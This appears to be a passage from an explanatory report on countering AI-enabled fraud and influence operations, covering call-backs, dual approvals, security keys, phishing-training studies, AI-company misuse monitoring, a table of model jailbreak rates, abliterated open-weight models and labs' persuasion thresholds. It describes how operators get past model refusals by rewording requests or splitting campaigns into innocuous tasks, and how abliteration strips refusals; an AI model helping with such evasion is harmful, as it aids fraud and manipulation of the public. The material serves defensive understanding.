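A detector's warning or a label helps only if somebody notices and acts on it. An organisation can instead arrange its work so that an employee who completely believes a lie still can't hand over the money or the account alone. Besides a convincing story, the deceiver then needs something else, such as control of a particular phone or a second employee's approval.

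### Call-backs, second approvals and sign-in keys

Suppose a finance employee gets a call that seems to come from the chief executive, asking for a payment to a new account. Under a call-back rule, the employee hangs up, looks up the chief executive's number in the company directory and calls it. The attacker normally can't answer the chief executive's real phone, so the quality of the voice clone no longer matters. The number has to come from the company's records, because a number supplied by the attacker will lead back to the attacker.

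Attackers can get round the call-back rule by persuading someone to change the number in the directory weeks before, or by persuading a phone company to move the number to another SIM card. A call-back also fails if the attacker has deceived the real chief executive, who then confirms the payment. Exceptions to the rule are probably a more common weakness, so it has to apply to the chief executive too, and staff have to know that nobody will punish them for delaying a genuine payment.

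A company can also require two people to approve a payment. If each has a 10 percent chance of believing a false request, and they judge it independently, both will approve 1 percent of false requests. If the second person trusts the first and approves half of the false requests that the first has passed, both will approve 5 percent. In the Arup fraud, a second approver who joined the same video call would have seen the same fake colleagues, so the second person needs to check through a separate channel. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, so a company that requires a second approval only for large payments should apply its threshold to the combined total as well as to each transfer.

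Software projects can use the same rule. If two maintainers must approve each change, an attacker can't get malicious code accepted by pressuring just one of them, but many small projects have only one maintainer.

Sign-in keys protect accounts. A key is a small device, or a function built into a phone or laptop, and it works roughly as follows:

1. When the employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a secret code for that site's address and gives the site a matching public code.
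2. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, and the browser tells the key the address of the page that is asking.
3. The key signs the number with the secret for that address, and the site checks the signature with the public code.

A physical security key uses a separate secret for each site address, so it has none that works on a copy of the sign-in page at a different address. The employee also has no code to read out to a caller. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had had no confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring physical keys in early 2017. A password manager that fills in a password only on the correct site gives some of the same protection, but an employee can still copy the password into a fake page by hand.

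Security keys don't stop device code phishing, the method used by the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, because the victim approves the attacker's sign-in on the genuine page. A company can turn off device code sign-in for staff who don't need it. Keys also don't help once malware has taken over a computer where the employee is already signed in. If the site still accepts a texted code as a fallback, the attacker will ask for that code instead.

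The help desk can defeat this protection by registering a new key for an impostor. Replacing a key therefore has to be at least as hard as stealing one. For example, the employee might have to collect the new key in person, or the help desk might call the employee's manager on a known number and wait a few hours before activating it. Either measure is a real inconvenience for someone locked out on a business trip.

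### Whether training staff works

Most large employers also rely on training, and many send staff simulated phishing emails and show advice to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this approach at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The study covered 19,789 employees and ten different emails over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

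Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the holiday message. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

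Training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 percentage points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one success. If 10 percent of untrained staff would click, an attacker who emails ten of them has a 65 percent chance of at least one click. Training would lower that chance to about 58 percent. With a hundred recipients, the chance is above 99.9 percent with or without training.

The effect is small partly because few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The hospital also required a separate annual security course, and Ho and colleagues found no sign that employees who had recently taken it did better.

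Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a similar trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They compared lectures, lectures with exercises, and no training, and found no significant effect on clicks or on reports to the security team. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, probably too few to detect an effect of 1.7 percentage points when click rates were between 7 and 15 percent. The two trials' results are therefore compatible.

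Training might even do harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email were about twice as likely as others to click on the next, mostly because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the advice page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because people learn that a mistake has no consequences. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a message largely removed the effect. Everyone who clicked saw a page, though, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking.

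Supporters of training say that such studies test a weak form of it. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, a company that sells training, responds to the San Diego study. He acknowledges his bias but says that customers who train and test staff at least monthly see click rates fall from more than 30 percent to under 5 percent. These figures have no control group, and a company can lower its click rate just by sending emails that are easier to spot. The San Diego hospital also sent simulated emails about once a month, and its annual course used KnowBe4's material.

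Compulsory training appeared to work in one study. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies who had to complete a short course after each mistake before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 percent at the end of the year. This study had no untrained group either, and failure rates for individual emails ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so a change in the mix of emails could explain much of the fall.

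Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of those who failed once never failed again. But even if nobody had learned anything, and everyone had the study's average 5.1 percent chance of failing on each of ten emails, about 78 percent of those who failed would have failed only once.

Grimes's stronger argument is that technical defences let some attacks through. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even a filter that was 99.9 percent successful could let through roughly 15,000 malicious messages. The hospital's security chief, Scott Currie, still uses training alongside technology.

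When staff report a message, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox. In 36 to 55 percent of the cases that Rozema and Davis examined, somebody reported the simulated email before anyone in the same group clicked. Training didn't speed up reporting, so a visible reporting button and a team that reacts within minutes may help more than another course. Ho and colleagues would spend limited money on sign-in keys and password managers before training.

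### What AI companies can see and stop

AI companies can intervene before deceptive messages written with their models reach any employee or voter. An operator often drafts posts, invents personas and tests software days or weeks before publishing anything. Social media platforms see only the finished posts, while the AI company may have the instructions used to produce them, including the intended audience and the client's name.

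A misuse classifier is a program that scores conversations for signs of prohibited use. A high score can block a reply or alert human investigators, who then look for linked accounts. If they confirm an operation, the company can ban the accounts and pass technical details to platforms, other AI companies and the police. Published reports help outsiders recognise the same methods elsewhere. Anthropic says it used each case in its September 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards.

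A ban may not stop someone who uses another customer's access. Anthropic describes a criminal who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any record of the key's owner would have led investigators to the company it was stolen from.

Model refusals have a mixed record. Models have tended to refuse the most aggressive requests, such as naming real people as militants, while translating, editing and programming for the same operators. Much of this help was work that an honest customer might also request, and an operator can divide a campaign into such tasks. An operator who gets a refusal can also reword the request or do that part by hand. A company that reviews a whole account over several weeks has a better chance of recognising the campaign than a model that sees one request.

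### Eight models compared

*Beyond Spam Bots*, published by NATO StratCom COE in April 2026, measured how often eight models gave answers that broke safety rules. The testers sent each model many hostile prompts, some plain and others disguised in various ways. The table shows the share of prompts that drew such an answer. Most of the model versions tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

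| Model version | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral-Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI, safeguards removed | 80% | 74.5% |

"Other harmful content" includes help with crimes and weapons. Several models that almost always refused such requests still wrote misinformation most of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote misinformation almost as often as the model with no safeguards, but produced other harmful content far less often. Developers seem to have trained these models much more thoroughly against giving dangerous instructions than against writing false news, which is also harder to define.

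Even the lowest score would not stop a patient operator. If 5.75 percent of attempts succeed, an operator needs about 17 attempts on average for one success. But 17 suspicious requests from one account give a classifier many more chances to detect that account, so refusals and monitoring work better together than either does alone.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this depends on the operator using a company's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and alter it. The last model in the table is an open-weight model that somebody had "abliterated", meaning they had removed its tendency to refuse. According to NATO StratCom COE, the technique is public and takes little expertise. The developer has no account to ban and no record of the conversations, and it can't withdraw copies that people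 have already downloaded.

Rules on open-weight models would have to overcome competing interests. Many honest companies and researchers use such models to avoid sending private data to someone else. NATO StratCom COE suggests that Western defence agencies could use abliterated models in their own information operations.

Monitoring by AI companies remains useful because many operators still prefer commercial chatbots, and some who run their own models also use a commercial chatbot carelessly, as in the Chinese law enforcement campaign. Fewer operators will need commercial services as open-weight models improve, but the call-back rule works equally well whichever model produced the voice.

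### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the highest persuasion threshold, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

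OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that it would address it through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

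The persuasion experiments partly support OpenAI's decision, because effects on opinion build up slowly and mostly fade within months, but an election result is harder to reverse. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of research subjects. The objection has merit, because the original threshold described a future model far more persuasive than any that existed. OpenAI could have kept checking for such a model without claiming that it was close.

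Harmful manipulation has since returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks and includes influence operations and election interference under it. OpenAI sets capability levels for the other three risks but not for this one. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has also overhauled its original framework again because of models' growing ability to hack, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

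Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its category (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. The company marks the threshold as exploratory and may change it.

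Google DeepMind must write a safety case before releasing a model that reaches the threshold. A safety case is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against model theft, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. OpenAI also considered the speed of harm, but as a criterion for leaving risks out altogether.

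Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments to test how often its models try to manipulate people and how well they succeed. It measures participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns each person to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or material that involves no AI. Afterwards it measures their attitudes again and gives them a chance to act.

The framework gives no figure for a "substantial" change. In several experiments, conversations with AI have moved opinions by about ten points, and the company decides whether that counts as substantial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The framework also lets the company consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would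 then add less risk. OpenAI reserved a similar right in 2025, though it promised to announce any use of it. The reasoning is sound for one release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

### Takedowns and public exposure

Social media companies can remove an operation that no AI company noticed. Investigators at Meta, for instance, look for networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them, and try to remove a whole network at once. They can identify a network by its shared servers, payment details and working hours, so the method works even if every post is true and well written. NATO StratCom COE also recommends looking for coordination before judging individual posts.

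A takedown hurts an operator most when it removes an audience. It is little more than an inconvenience for the many operations with hardly any followers. Removal can also backfire if followers take it as proof that somebody is hiding the truth.

Some governments have units that expose foreign influence operations. The French agency Viginum, founded in 2021, publishes technical evidence about who runs them. In February 2024 it described the network behind the Pravda websites, a year before NewsGuard tested how often chatbots repeated the network's claims. Such reports give journalists and AI developers a list of sites to distrust.

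The United States closed or reduced several of its units for countering foreign influence in 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to the Global Engagement Center. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials said such work had led the government to censor Americans.

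That concern is reasonable when officials press a platform to remove lawful posts. It applies much less to a unit that publishes evidence that a foreign agency runs a website, because readers can still visit the site. An agency could publish such evidence without pressing platforms to remove anything. The harm from the closures is hard to measure, because operations that nobody exposes aren't counted. AI companies and universities can fill part of the gap, but they lack the intercepted messages and agents' reports that intelligence services can use to identify an operation's client.

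### Warning people in advance

People have usually seen a false story by the time it is exposed. Psychologists have therefore tried "inoculation", or "prebunking", which shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique before they encounter a real one. For example, they might watch a cartoon that explains how a false choice between two options works.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that short videos helped people recognise manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally loaded language. They then showed two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, put a single question to about 22,600 users. Those who had seen a video were roughly 5 percentage points more likely to correctly identify the technique.

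The effect is small, but each view cost only about five cents, so a government or charity could reach millions of people. A video about a technique also has an advantage over a warning about one story, because operators can invent new stories faster than anyone can list them. The YouTube test didn't measure whether viewers believed or shared fewer false stories, or whether they remembered the lesson a month later.

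Inoculation lessons, like general warnings about deepfakes, can make people suspicious of accurate news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players mostly became more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. NATO StratCom COE says inoculation may also make people overconfident.
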